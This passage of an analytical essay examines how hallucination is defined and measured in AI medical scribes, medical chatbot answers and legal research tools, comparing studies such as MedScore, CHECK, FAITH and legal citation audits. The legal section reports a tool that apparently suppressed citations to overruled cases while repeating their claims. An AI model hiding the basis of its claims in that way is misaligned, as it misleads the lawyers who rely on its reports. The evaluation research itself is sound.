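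The paper's table includes two fabrications that both judges caught, a family history of colorectal cancer and an allergy to sulfonamides, neither of which appears in the sample note. The table shows that the inference-aware judge can reject obvious inventions, but not whether it would catch the subtler errors the model actually made.

### Why a matching average is weak evidence

The judge and the clinicians could flag similar shares of claims on average without flagging the same claims, but Vachhani and colleagues treat the closeness of 9.1% and 10.4% as evidence that the inference-aware judge agrees with clinicians. Suppose the 100 notes contained 1,000 claims, of which the judge flagged 91 and the clinicians 104. The two sets could share anywhere from 0 to 91 claims. If they shared 45, about half of the judge's flags would be false alarms by the clinicians' standard, and the judge would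 miss more than half of the claims the clinicians flagged.

Fox and colleagues reviewed the suspected errors in 115 notes in two ways, once with a single strict AI reviewer and once with a panel that added a second reviewer and a tiebreaker. Both methods flagged 32 notes (27.8%), but the panel left out five that the single reviewer had flagged and included five others. Two methods built around the same reviewer will overlap more than a judge and a group of clinicians might, so the match in the Augnito study could conceal a larger difference.

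Vachhani and colleagues also don't report how many annotators produced the human figure, how often they agreed or what instructions they followed. If the annotators worked from the five tiers, the match would show only that people and a model can apply the same rule and reach similar totals. If they used their own judgement, it would be better evidence that the rule reflects medical practice. The company also has an interest in the result, because its product looks better under the more generous standard.

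Clinicians may not share a single standard. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by another vendor in which ten outside clinicians decided whether an automated judge's flags were genuine. The clinicians' agreement was 0.24 on a chance-corrected scale where 1 is perfect. With agreement this low, an automated judge could match one group of clinicians and differ sharply from another.

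Fox and colleagues respond directly to the Augnito paper in *One note in three*. They argue that neither the strict nor the lenient standard should be called correct, and that an error rate can be interpreted only alongside the method that produced it. In their test, changing only the review instruction raised the share of suspected errors that a model upheld from 9.3% to 79.0%.

That argument is sound for comparing published rates but less useful to a hospital that has to choose a standard. A hospital can reasonably prefer one standard for a given purpose. For example, a doctor who edits a draft minutes after the consultation can accept or delete an inferred diagnosis, which a specialist reading the note a month later can't do.

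### What makes an inference reasonable

The inference standard depends largely on what "reasonable" means, and other companies have defined the word more tightly. *The Science of Confabulation Elimination*, a 2025 paper from Abridge, another maker of AI scribes, separates reasonable inferences from questionable ones. An inference is reasonable if other interpretations are highly unlikely and most clinicians would confidently make the same one from the transcript alone. It is questionable if it is plausible but other interpretations are too. Abridge's example of a reasonable inference is a note that mentions diabetes after a conversation about continuing metformin and monitoring HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar.

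By that standard, the ulcer diagnosis looks questionable, because reflux is a plausible alternative and the doctor had ordered a test instead of settling on a cause. "Suspected peptic ulcer disease" would pass more easily, because it claims only that an ulcer is a serious possibility. Abridge concedes that the line is subjective and that clinicians may disagree about a particular inference.

A judge from the company Composo takes a similar approach. Fox, who works there, and colleagues print its full instructions. The judge accepts paraphrases, conventional phrases and conclusions that follow directly from stated facts. If a doctor says "heart sounds clear", the note may say that there were no murmurs, gallops or rubs. But the judge must flag a diagnosis that the doctor was still investigating, and any duration or quantity that the patient didn't give.

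One example in those instructions is close to the ulcer case. A patient has had chest pain for "maybe a year", and the doctor orders a heart tracing and probably a stress test. The note gives the diagnosis as stable angina, chest pain caused by narrowed heart arteries. The instructions count this as an error, because the tests are meant to show whether the patient has angina. Applied to the stomach-pain consultation, the same rule would probably reject both "Peptic ulcer disease" and the 15 pack-years. In another example, the doctor says that a sore knee "could be a strain or early arthritis", and the instructions accept a note that lists both as possibilities.

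Both companies' judges allow clinical inference, but they would probably reach different verdicts on the central claim in Augnito's own sample. Much of the dispute is about whether an uncertain inference must be stated as uncertain. A rule that accepts "likely peptic ulcer disease" and rejects the bare diagnosis would preserve most of what Vachhani and colleagues want to protect, without giving later readers a false impression of certainty.

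### Inferring a diagnosis and recording an unstated action

Keeping the uncertainty doesn't solve the problem of the specialist referral. Symptoms, drugs and test results can make a diagnosis more or less probable because it is a claim about the patient's body, but an entry in the Plan is normally a claim about what the doctor decided. The patient's symptoms can show that a referral would be wise, but only something the doctor said, wrote or did can show that the doctor planned one. A guideline describes what doctors ought to do in such cases, so it is poor evidence of what this doctor did.

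Vachhani and colleagues blur this distinction. They list Plan entries that reflect clinical guidelines among the literal judge's false alarms, such as an order for an HbA1c test in a patient with classic symptoms of diabetes, even though their own must-flag list covers tests that nobody mentioned. If the doctor never ordered the test, the entry is false, however sensible the test would have been. A colleague who reads the note may assume that a result is coming and not order the test.

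Commercial scribes already make related mistakes. In the comparison by Fox and colleagues, 32 findings were planned investigations that the note recorded as done. In one, the patient still had to arrange a heart tracing with reception, but the note recorded that the clinic had performed it that day. In another group of findings, the notes recorded a choice between two antibiotics as two prescriptions. The clinicians had at least mentioned these tests or drugs, so a plan that comes entirely from a guideline has less support.

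The referral in the ulcer note is a milder case than the HbA1c order, because "consider" suggests a future option rather than reporting a completed act. The doctor who signs the note could also read the suggestion, agree with it and adopt it into the plan. This is a fair defence of a draft, provided that the doctor notices the addition. But the software has still started to give clinical advice, and nothing in the note separates its advice from the doctor's.

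Some unstated plans are better supported than others. The note also includes a plan to treat *H. pylori*, if the test is positive, with drugs other than penicillin. The doctor didn't say this, but had ordered the test and had just heard about the penicillin allergy, and the usual treatment includes amoxicillin, a penicillin. A warning such as "Penicillin allergy: avoid amoxicillin" would be well founded and would give the same protection without attributing a treatment decision to the doctor.

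Who originated a claim can affect how a scribe is regulated. The Therapeutic Goods Administration, which regulates medical devices in Australia, does not treat a scribe as a medical device if it only records and summarises what the health professional said. A scribe is likely to be one if it generates diagnoses, investigations, treatments or follow-up recommendations that the professional did not identify. Harradine (2026), in *Software and AI compliance and reforms*, a presentation for the regulator, treats differential diagnoses, the lists of possible causes that doctors consider, the same way. Suppliers must enter a scribe that is a medical device in a national register before selling it, unless an exemption applies.

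A scribe designed to add the ulcer diagnosis and the referral would therefore probably count as a medical device in Australia. Such additions seem to be common. *TGA weighs in on AI discussions*, from the Royal Australian College of General Practitioners (RACGP), quotes a TGA report in which users say that scribes frequently propose diagnoses or treatments beyond those the clinician gave. The TGA's rule governs how a company may sell its product, and it can apply even to an inferred diagnosis that is medically correct. The rule classes both an inferred diagnosis and an unstated referral as new clinical content from the software, but there is a good argument for the inference standard only in the case of the diagnosis.

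### A short list of permitted inferences

A checker can work from a written list instead of asking a judge what is reasonable. In *A real-world feasibility evaluation of LLM-based clinical prediction*, Liu, Brown and colleagues (2026) had language models summarise how ill each emergency department patient was, then used the summaries to predict which patients would return and need admission within nine days. Because an invented illness could distort the prediction, they used such a list to check the summaries for unsupported facts.

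Their check covered conditions, medications, measurements and procedures that a summary attributed to the patient. A fact counted as unsupported if the program couldn't match it to the patient's structured data or to a summary of the notes. The rules allowed common clinical inferences, such as anaemia from low haemoglobin, hypertension from raised blood pressure, and pyuria (white blood cells in the urine) from a urine test.

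These inferences are much shorter than the one from stomach pain to an ulcer. Anaemia means low haemoglobin, and a urine test can show pyuria directly. The inference to hypertension is less secure, since pain or fear can raise a patient's blood pressure in an emergency department, and doctors usually want repeated readings before they diagnose it. Writing the rule down helps because a critic can remove the hypertension entry and run the check again. An instruction to accept any reasonable inference leaves that choice to the model for each claim.

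With these rules, about 24.2% of the summaries by Gemini 2.5 Flash contained at least one unsupported fact, compared with 21.7% for Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model. These rates are shares of summaries, so they can't be compared with the Augnito rates, which appear to be shares of claims. Most of the unsupported facts were conditions (89% for Gemini and 83% for Qwen).

Liu and colleagues call the result a conservative screening signal. They ran the check at only one of their two medical centres, and neither physicians nor an LLM judge reviewed the flags. The check misses invented narrative, wrong judgements of severity and any fact outside its list of medical concepts. To reduce false alarms, it also ignores family history, differential diagnoses and anything hypothetical. It would therefore not flag the invented family history of colorectal cancer that both of Augnito's judges rejected.

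## The view that evidence outside the text decides

Suppose the ulcer patient had typed his symptoms into a chatbot instead of seeing a doctor. The reply might explain that regular ibuprofen can damage the stomach lining, and advise him to stop taking it and to see a doctor if the pain gets worse. None of this is in his message, so a source-only checker given only that message would label all of the advice unaddressed, whether it was good or dangerous. The inference standard doesn't help much either, because nobody could infer the pharmacology of ibuprofen from a description of pain.

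Under the outside-evidence standard, the checker compares the reply with medical papers, a reference database or the web. Somebody therefore has to choose which statements in the reply can be checked and which body of evidence should decide them. Checking against a consultation transcript would largely have settled both choices.

### Which statements can be checked

FActScore's way of splitting text suits biographies, where almost every sentence states a fact about a named person. Medical answers are conversational and full of conditions, so Huang and colleagues designed MedScore's splitting step for them. Their main dataset, AskDocsAI, contains doctors' answers rewritten by a language model. They also tried the method on PUMA, a collection of 10,067 answers to 3,195 users' questions. These answers did not come from doctors and are generally shorter and of lower quality.

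A splitter could make several mistakes when breaking the chatbot's reply to the ulcer patient into claims. It might produce "It can damage the stomach lining" without specifying what "it" is, so no search could find evidence for the claim. It might add a claim that isn't in the reply, such as that ibuprofen caused this man's ulcer. Or it might turn "see a doctor if the pain gets worse" into "The patient should see a doctor", which drops the condition.

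Dropping a condition from a claim changes what the checker judges. "Go to the emergency department if the pain gets worse" can be sound advice for someone with mild stomach pain, but "Go to the emergency department" is poor advice for most such people. A checker that sees only the shortened version may reject a claim that the answer didn't make. It may also accept a dangerous one. "You can take ibuprofen if you have no history of ulcers" becomes dangerous without its condition, but a checker may still accept the shortened claim because ibuprofen is a common painkiller.

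MedScore also leaves out sympathy and personal narrative. No medical paper can confirm that a writer is sorry to hear about someone's pain, or that a doctor once treated a similar patient. If a checker marked these sentences as unsupported claims, a kind answer would score lower than a curt one with the same medical content. If it marked them as supported, adding pleasantries could raise an answer's score.

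In the first version of their paper (May 2025), Huang and colleagues examined the claims that three methods extracted from the same three responses. FActScore produced 75 claims, of which 14 were valid. MedScore produced 39, with 28 valid. VeriScore, which is designed to extract only verifiable claims, produced 10, with nine valid. VeriScore had the highest share of valid claims but yielded about a third as many of them as MedScore, and it extracted no claims from some answers. Those answers have no score, because the formula would divide zero by zero. Three responses are too few to rank the methods precisely, but the gap between 14 valid claims in 75 and 28 in 39 is hard to attribute to chance.

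A valid claim may still not be worth checking. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MEDFACT*, built a Chinese dataset of 7,409 claims from a language model's answers to 1,321 medical questions, and filtered the claims before searching for evidence. A model judged whether each claim was worth checking based on its popularity, public interest, impact and timeliness, and people then reviewed the model's judgments. In one example, a patient with gastritis asked about heartburn and nausea. The filter kept the claim that proton pump inhibitors reduce stomach acid and dropped the claim that a hot-water bottle on the abdomen can relieve stomach pain.

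The filter saves work, and few people would want a checker to spend as long on claims about hot-water bottles as on claims about drugs. But popularity and public interest are poor guides to harm. A wrong dose for a rare disease could kill the person who asked, even though the topic interests almost nobody else. The "impact" criterion should catch that case if the filtering model has enough knowledge to recognize the danger. The filter also changes what a score means. An answer with ten trivial truths and one serious error scores much lower once the trivial truths are removed, and the lower score may be the better measure for a patient.

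### The same answers under different evidence

MedScore can judge a claim against the judging model's internal knowledge, a reference text chosen for the purpose, or passages retrieved from a large medical collection. In the May 2025 version, Huang and colleagues scored the same answers against four sources of evidence, and the score was 63.0%, 70.5%, 93.4% or 95.1% depending on the source.

The scores differ so much because they measure different things. Using a judge that relies on its own knowledge measures whether a second model rates the first one's claims as true. This involves no document search that could fail, but two models trained on similar text may share the same mistake. Comparing the answer with a chosen reference, such as a doctor's own reply to the question, measures how close the answer is to that reply, so correct advice that the doctor left out counts against the answer.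 Checking against retrieved literature measures whether the search found a passage that supports the claim. Only this third method gives readers published evidence to inspect, but it penalizes claims when the search misses the evidence or no paper covers them.

One claim in the data was about recovery after wrist surgery. The judge marked it false, although the few papers that the search returned did not mention recovery time and so could not show that the claim was wrong. A developer who read "false" might remove a correct statement from the answer, and a patient might distrust the doctor who made it.

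Chen and colleagues' labels show how common this situation is. The researchers took evidence for each claim from the top three Google results. A model proposed labels from a set of five, and two students with medical backgrounds reviewed them.

| Label | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| Supported | 66.4% |
| Partially supported | 20.7% |
| Uncertain (related evidence that doesn't settle the claim) | 10.1% |
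| Not applicable (irrelevant evidence) | 1.8% |
| Refuted | 1.0% |

The last three rows make up about 13% of the claims. A checker that merged them into one "unsupported" label would flag roughly 950 claims, but the evidence contradicts only about 72 of them. On this material, a reader could therefore learn almost nothing from the label alone about whether a claim is wrong. The low share of refuted claims doesn't prove that the answers were accurate, since three web pages can easily lack the information needed to refute a false claim.

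Models have trouble distinguishing uncertain claims from those with at least some support. One model was given a claim about the normal range of a liver enzyme and a passage that described the test without giving a range. It answered "partially supported" when the correct label was "uncertain", apparently because the passage was about the right enzyme. People also had trouble, though less, with an F1 of 96% on supported claims and 70% on uncertain ones.

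### A separate label for gaps

CHECK, a system that Garcia-Fernandez, Felipe and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy AI for Medicine*, describe, avoids the merger by putting two questions to its judge. The first is whether the judge can deduce the statement from a database of clinical trials. The second is whether it can deduce the statement's negation. Two yes-or-no answers give four outcomes:

- Yes to the first question only makes the statement a fact, with a score of 1.
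- Yes to the second only makes it a hallucination, with a score of 0.
- Yes to both suggests that the database is inconsistent or the judge has erred, and the score is 0.5.
- No to both is a "coverage gap", also with a score of 0.5.

The researchers tested this on 15 questions that clinicians wrote about each of 100 trials. Llama 3.3 70B answered all 1,500 questions three times, each time with different information. The last column below gives the combined rate of hallucinations and coverage gaps, which is the rate that a checker with a single "unsupported" label would report.

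| What the model received | Fact | Hallucination | Coverage gap | Hallucination plus gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial title only | 38% | 31% | 29% | 60% |
| Raw trial record | 78% | 3.6% | 16% | 19.6% |
| Structured summary of the trial | 97% | 0.3% | 2% | 2.3% |

With the raw record, merging the labels would multiply the apparent error rate by more than five. Garcia-Fernandez and colleagues think the gaps from the raw record were mostly true details missing from their database, while those from the title alone were more often invented. The same label can therefore call for opposite responses, depending on how much information the model was given.

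The table shows that the fall from 31% to 0.3% came from giving the model a better text to answer from, although the paper's abstract credits CHECK. The structured summaries are part of the same database that the judge used as evidence, and one Llama model wrote the summaries, answered the questions and judged the answers. The 0.3% is a good result for faithfulness to a supplied summary, but it does little to show how well CHECK would catch errors in an answer to a question from an unknown user.

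Where its database has gaps, CHECK uses a second method that doesn't need one. Five language models each assign a probability to every successive word of the answer, and a classifier examines those probabilities. The premise is that different models tend to give consistently high probabilities to a true statement, and scattered or low ones to an invented statement. On the trial questions, this classifier reached an AUROC of 0.95. *Learning the Phenotype of Medical Hallucinations*, a later preprint on the system, reports 0.95 to 0.98 across a wider range of tasks and models, including GPT-5.

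People tested the classifier on gaps by reviewing the ten it rated most likely to be hallucinations and the ten it rated least likely. They disagreed with it on one of the 20. That is encouraging, but any useful classifier does best at its extremes, and the test left out the doubtful cases in the middle. Many of the low-risk gaps were true statements that the database supported, but the judge had missed that support because of their wording.

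The classifier can miss outdated medical advice if all five models learned it, because they will agree on it confidently. When the database contradicts the advice, CHECK detects the conflict and sends the answer to a person. If the database doesn't cover the advice, there is no conflict to detect, so only the human review that CHECK also requires for such gaps could catch the mistake.

### When retrieved papers mislead

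Separate labels are useful only if the checker can assign them correctly, which depends on the evidence it retrieves. Deka and Singh (2026), in *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts*, studied this with 17,803 health claims from five existing datasets, each labelled supported, contradicted or unaddressed. They describe how a model will accept too many claims if it treats any paper on the right topic as support, and reject too many if it treats missing evidence as contradiction. The wrist-surgery verdict is an example of the second error.

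They gave their checkers three inputs: the claim alone, the claim with abstracts retrieved from PubMed (the main index of biomedical papers), and the claim with the reference evidence that came with the dataset. The scores below are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three labels, so the rarer labels count as much as the common one.

| Input | Trained classifiers | Language models giving only a label |
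|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 0.547 | 0.331 |
| Claim and PubMed abstracts | 0.386 | 0.343 |
| Claim and reference evidence | 0.692 | 0.648 |

Good evidence nearly doubled the language models' score, so they were able to use it. PubMed abstracts barely helped them, and made the classifiers perform much worse than they did with no evidence. The PubMed search returned results for 87% of the claims, but when the researchers knew which paper a claim came from, that paper was among the top ten results only 22% of the time.

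To see where retrieval helped, Deka and Singh divided the benefit of the retrieved abstracts by the benefit of the reference evidence. Suppose a checker gives the correct label a probability of 0.4 from the claim alone and 0.8 with the reference evidence, a gain of 0.4. If the retrieved abstracts raise the probability from 0.4 to 0.5, the score is 0.25. If they lower it to 0.3, the score is −0.25. Deka and Singh limited each score to between −1 and 1 and averaged the scores over the claims for which the reference evidence helped.

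Abstracts recovered 0.68 of the gain on PubMedQA, a set of research questions built from PubMed abstracts, and 0.44 on SciFact, whose claims come from scientific papers. They recovered −0.38 on PUBHEALTH, which covers public-health reporting and misinformation. Checking a news claim may require a government document or an official guideline, and an abstract on a related subject uses similar terms but doesn't contain the information needed.

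The result for HealthFC, another set of public health claims, is less clear. The recovery score, measured with trained classifiers, was −0.22, but the language models improved from 0.335 to 0.471 on the same claims when they received the abstracts. HealthFC contributed only 73 test claims, so both figures are uncertain, but together they suggest that whether an abstract misleads a model depends partly on the type of model.

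An obvious remedy is to retrieve only where retrieval helps. Deka and Singh simulated this by using abstracts for the datasets with positive recovery scores and the claim alone for the rest, which raised the classifiers' score from 0.547 to 0.567. The gain was small, even though they had the advantage of using results from the same test to decide which datasets got abstracts.

Some of the systems wrote their own evidence passage along with the verdict. Two biotechnology master's students reviewed 100 of these outputs and agreed with each other only modestly. They gave the same opinion of the verdict on 69 outputs, and considered the verdict correct in 13 of those. A passage that sounds like a summary of the literature is therefore weak evidence that the literature contains those findings.

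### Checking against a map of medical knowledge

A checker can avoid searching papers altogether by using a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between concepts. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs*, built a system called FAITH on the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), which combines more than 200 medical vocabularies and holds over 23 million links among 3.4 million concepts. FAITH scores an answer in four steps:

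1. GPT-4o rewrites the answer as claims with three parts: a subject, a relation and an object. "Dry cough is a symptom of bronchiectasis" is an example.
2. The system matches the subject and object to concepts in the graph, so that the British "haemoptysis" and the American "hemoptysis" (coughing up blood) lead to the same place.
3. It finds the shortest path of links between the two concepts.
4. It scores the claim from that path and averages the scores of all the claims.

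The score starts from how similar in meaning the links on the path are to the relation in the claim, because a drug may be linked directly to a disease either as a treatment for it or as something to avoid. The system then divides this similarity by a penalty that grows with each intermediate concept, and grows more if that concept is very general and has many connections. The penalty shrinks when the links on the path tend to occur in the graph alongside the relation in the claim.

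This example assumes that a claim's relation has a similarity of 0.9 to every link on the path and, for simplicity, that the co-occurrence terms are 1. A direct link has a penalty of 1, so the claim scores 0.9. One obscure concept in between raises the penalty to about 2 and halves the score to 0.45. If that concept is instead a hub such as "disease", with a centrality of 0.01 on FAITH's measure, the penalty is about 3.7 and the score falls to 0.24. Almost everything in medicine connects to "disease", so such a path is poor evidence that two things are closely related. Negative scores suggest a contradiction.

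Twenty British clinicians rated whole answers to 16 questions, and FAITH's scores correlated with their ratings at 0.696, higher than any other automatic method in the comparison. Zhou and colleagues also asked the clinicians to mark the most incorrect claim in each answer they had faulted. FAITH identified those claims with a precision of 0.65 and a recall of 0.59, though in 84% of cases the marked claim was among its five lowest-scoring ones. A reviewer could use this shortlist to decide which claims to check first, but FAITH is too imprecise to delete claims automatically.

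FAITH labels a claim "unverifiable" if it can't match the subject or object to the graph, and leaves it out of the average. Suppose an answer contains ten claims, of which evidence supports six and contradicts one, and the other three mention a drug too new to be in the graph. Counting supported claims out of all ten would give 60%. Excluding the three unmatched claims, as FAITH does, would give six out of seven, or 86%. The second figure is fairer as long as the reader also learns that three claims, which may well be the riskiest, went unchecked.

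The exclusion covers only missing concepts. If the graph has both the drug and the disease but lacks the link between them, FAITH will take a longer path through other concepts and give the claim a low score. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that gaps in the graph can make true claims look false. FAITH's performance fell when they deleted a fifth of the concepts at random or added false links.

The three-part format of subject, relation and object has no obvious place for a condition, such as the one in "See a doctor if the pain gets worse." Doses, durations and degrees of certainty are hard to fit for the same reason. A knowledge graph is therefore best suited to textbook facts about symptoms, causes and treatments, which leave out much of what a worried patient needs to hear.

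### Correct conclusions that the document doesn't back

Evidence can also be missing for a conclusion that experts accept. Liang, Sheffield and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination*, examined a routine task in reviewing medical research, judging whether a trial's design could have biased its results. They used 97 randomised trials from a Cochrane systematic review of community mental health programmes. The Cochrane reviewers had already rated each trial with a standard questionnaire that covered, for example, how researchers assigned people to groups and handled missing data.

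Three OpenAI models (GPT-5, o3-mini and GPT-3.5) answered the same questionnaire from the trial reports and explained each answer. For every answer, a keyword search retrieved the five most relevant passages from the report. GPT-5 then judged the answer as supported, contradicted, not found or out of scope, and had to quote the passage behind its verdict. The trial report is both the text under discussion and the evidence, so the standard is close to source-only. The study adds a direct comparison between whether an answer is correct, judged by the human reviewers' ratings, and whether it is supported.

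The models usually reached the same conclusion as the reviewers. On the overall risk of bias, reduced to two categories, GPT-5 and o3-mini matched the reviewers every time and GPT-3.5 matched them 97% of the time. (The abstract reports a range of 90% to 98% across all parts of the questionnaire, but the detailed results include figures between 78% and 83% for missing data and for how the trials measured outcomes.) Yet the judge found support for only 60% to 65% of the models' answers, with GPT-5 highest at 64.3%.

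Liang and colleagues count the remaining third or so as hallucinations. They label contradicted and not-found answers separately but combine them in their headline figure, a more cautious rate that comes to 34.8% for GPT-5. Readers can't tell from that figure how many answers conflicted with the report.

Part of the third seems to reflect the checking method. Support rose steadily as the judge received three and then five passages instead of one, which suggests that some of the evidence was in the report but outside the passages provided. The questionnaire also allows the answer "no information", and a reviewer who says that a report never explains how the group assignments were concealed can't point to a sentence that proves it. The choice of judge also mattered, since GPT-3.5 put far more answers in the out-of-scope category than GPT-5, which had usually reached a definite verdict on them.

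The answers also affected the support rate. When the researchers reran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, support fell from 65.5% to 55.9% and accuracy from 89.5% to 77.7%, with no comparable change in how well the search worked. Less reasoning led to worse explanations as well as worse answers, and the method detected both.

Whether it matters that a correct answer is unsupported depends on who will use it. A Cochrane reviewer has to defend each rating, so a rating is unfinished until a passage supports it. A patient with an ulcer mostly needs the advice about ibuprofen to be right, and would lose little if the checker couldn't find the paper that established it.

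### Incomplete literature, changing guidelines and individual patients

One objection to the outside-evidence standard is that medical research covers some topics much better than others. There are thousands of papers on common drugs but few on how long to rest a wrist or whether a hot-water bottle eases stomach pain, though patients often ask about such things. A checker that relies on papers will find more support for an answer about drugs than for an equally sound answer about self-care. Published findings can also be wrong, and a checker that retrieves one early trial may pass a claim that later trials overturned. Using a wider range of sources reduces the coverage problem, and Deka and Singh suggest clinical guidelines and public health agencies for claims that PubMed covers badly. But wider sources also vary more in quality. Under Chen and colleagues' rules, any contradicting evidence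 is enough to refute a claim, so one carelessly written web page could cause a claim to be marked as refuted.

Guidelines are also difficult to check against because they change. Until 2021, the US Preventive Services Task Force recommended yearly lung scans from age 55 for people with at least 30 pack-years of smoking. It now recommends them from age 50 with at least 20 pack-years. A 54-year-old who quit ten years ago after 22 pack-years qualifies only under the new rule, so a checker's verdict on "You should have a yearly lung scan" depends on which edition it retrieves. The verdict also depends on the country, since England's screening programme invites people from age 55. Garcia-Fernandez and colleagues, whose system relies on a database, concede that keeping one up to date is laborious and that none can fully reflect how medicine is changing.

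A defender of the standard can answer that more specific labels would solve this problem. If each piece of evidence carries its date and country, the checker can label a claim "supported by current American guidance" instead of "supported", and a reader in Britain will know to look further. This is reasonable, but none of the verdict labels in MedScore, CHECK, FAITH or MedFact includes a place or a date.

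The hardest objection is that advice can be well supported in general and still harm an individual patient. "Treatment for *H. pylori* usually includes amoxicillin" is true, and any good medical source will support it, but the ulcer patient can't take the drug because he is allergic to penicillin. If a chatbot told him to take it, a checker that consulted only the literature might well pass the advice, while one that also had his record could catch the error. Advice to stop a drug, exercise more or drink plenty of water is likewise good in general but harmful to some people.

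Outside evidence can establish that a claim holds for patients of a certain kind, but not that a particular patient is one of them. In a hospital, the checker could compare the advice with both the literature and the patient's record, and flag any conflict. A public chatbot often has only what the person chose to type. The checker can then only see whether the answer states the exceptions in the evidence, such as "unless you are allergic to penicillin", and that works only if the splitting step has kept the condition attached to the claim.

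## What counts as unsupported in law, finance and science reporting

The arguments over medical notes are mostly about how far a claim may go beyond its source. Lawyers, accountants and scientists have older rules on that question, and a statement can break them even when a general checker would find matching text and pass it. For example, a lawyer may cite a real decision that a later court overruled, or an analyst may give the right revenue for the wrong quarter.

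### Law: a real case that does not back the claim

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested research tools that search a legal database and write an answer from what they find. One answer from Lexis+ AI stated that unauthorised camping on state-owned land in Missouri is a misdemeanour, and cited *Byrd v. State*. Checking that claim takes three steps:

1. Does the case exist? Yes.
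2. Does the opinion describe such a law? Yes.
3. What did the court decide? It struck the law down.

A checker that stops after the second step will mark the claim as supported. Judges routinely describe a statute, a party's argument or a lower court's ruling before rejecting it, so a passage in an opinion can contradict what the court held. In another example, Westlaw's tool credited a court with recognising players' property rights in the online game *Second Life*, when the court was only describing what the game's owner had announced.

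Magesh and colleagues first judge whether an answer is correct, and any false information makes it incorrect. If it is correct, they then judge whether it is grounded, meaning that it cites a source that supports the claim. In their example, an answer states that the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. The answer is grounded if it cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which established the right. It is "misgrounded" if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a real case about police questioning that doesn't support the claim. It is ungrounded if it has no citation.

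An answer counts as a hallucination if it is incorrect or misgrounded. Ungrounded answers and refusals count as incomplete because they assert nothing false. The camping answer is incorrect, so its citation is not judged separately.

These tests draw on two of the three standards. Correctness uses the outside-evidence standard, with current law as the evidence. Groundedness is closer to the source-only standard, but it also requires the source to have authority. A source-only checker would pass an answer that faithfully reports a decision from a court whose rulings don't apply where the user is, but Magesh and colleagues would call that answer misgrounded.

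Checking a legal claim against a single case is not enough, because a later decision may have overruled that case. Lexis+ AI presented the rule in *Arturo D.*, which allowed police to search a car for a driver's identity documents, as current law, and cited *People v. Lopez*, the decision that overturned the rule, as support. A checker that read only *Arturo D.* would find the rule but not the overruling. Legal publishers sell services that track how later courts have treated each case, and a checker needs something similar.

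A citation-tracking service can also hide reliance on overruled cases. Magesh and colleagues saw Westlaw's tool repeat propositions from overruled cases without citing them. They suspect that the software wrote the text first and then suppressed any citation that Westlaw's tracking service had flagged. The reader would then get the outdated claim without the reference that could have shown it was outdated.

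### How often the legal tools failed in 2024

The researchers publicly registered the test's 202 questions before running it. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam preparation, and 70 depended on a particular jurisdiction or a recent change in the law. Another 30 were about simple facts of cases, and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers ran the questions between March and May 2024 and graded the answers by hand. A reviewer who worked only from the written criteria regraded 48 answers and agreed with the original label on 85.4% of them.

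| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | About 20% | 62% | Just over one in six |

GPT-4, which had no legal database to search, hallucinated on 43% of the questions, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026).

Ask Practical Law AI and Lexis+ AI have similar rates in the last column, but Ask Practical Law AI, which searches only articles by its publisher's own lawyers, often gave no usable answer. Among complete answers, nearly half of Ask Practical Law AI's were hallucinations, compared with about a fifth of Lexis+ AI's. Longer answers are also more likely to fail, because one false statement is enough to fail a whole answer. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's 219. If each claim had a 4% chance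 of being wrong, an answer with five claims would fail 18% of the time and one with ten claims 34% of the time.

Both companies have changed their products since then, so LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises treating the study with caution. The distinction between correctness and groundedness has held up better than the rates, partly because it makes vendors' promises easier to test. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, which was true only in the sense that the links led to real documents.

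### Automatic citation checkers

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, identified more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations and tested whether AI systems could catch such errors. Their dataset has 1,300 short texts. A thousand are excerpts from appeal briefs that lawyers filed before 2022, and the researchers added errors to half of them. The other 300 are language models' statements of what a case held. The search agent with the highest recall used GPT-5 and could search the web and CourtListener, a free database of American court opinions.

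| Fault | Example | Share GPT-5 caught |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent case | A reference with an impossible volume number | Over 80% |
| Mismatched name | One case's name with another's reference | Over 80% |
| Misquotation | "Falls within" becomes "resides within" inside a quotation | 95.2% |
| Misrepresented content | A ruling on certain rules becomes a ruling on any private policy | 83.2% |
| Wrong page | Page 514 becomes page 511 | 52.8% |

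A general checker would have no reason to flag the misquotation, since the two phrases mean the same thing and even the source-only standard allows paraphrase. In a legal brief, though, it is an error because words in quotation marks must be exactly the court's. The wrong page number is a similar error. The case supports the claim, but a judge who turns to page 511 won't find the support there.

According to the paper's conclusion, misrepresented content is the hardest fault for every system to detect, but GPT-5 missed far more of the wrong page numbers than of the misrepresented content. It missed them partly because many page numbers are available only through the paid services Westlaw and LexisNexis, and about a fifth of the opinions the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers.

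GPT-5's agent caught 84.4% of the faults, but only 40.8% of its flags were right, so a law clerk using it would spend much of the time checking flagged citations that were sound. Claude Code, a commercial agent running Opus 4.8, caught 62.8% of the faults, and 76.1% of its flags were right. Both agents' flags would probably be right less often on ordinary filings, because faults are rarer there than in the dataset, where about a quarter of the citations are faulty.

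Many false alarms came from treating a missing record as proof that a citation was invented. The test included 132 valid citations that CourtListener's lookup couldn't find. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weaker model, flagged 65.9% of them. GPT-5 flagged only 25.0%, largely because it tried other sources first. In the terms used for medical claims, these citations were unaddressed, but Gemini often treated them as contradicted. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) goes further and attributes the error rates reported in legal studies to the coverage of the studies' reference databases.

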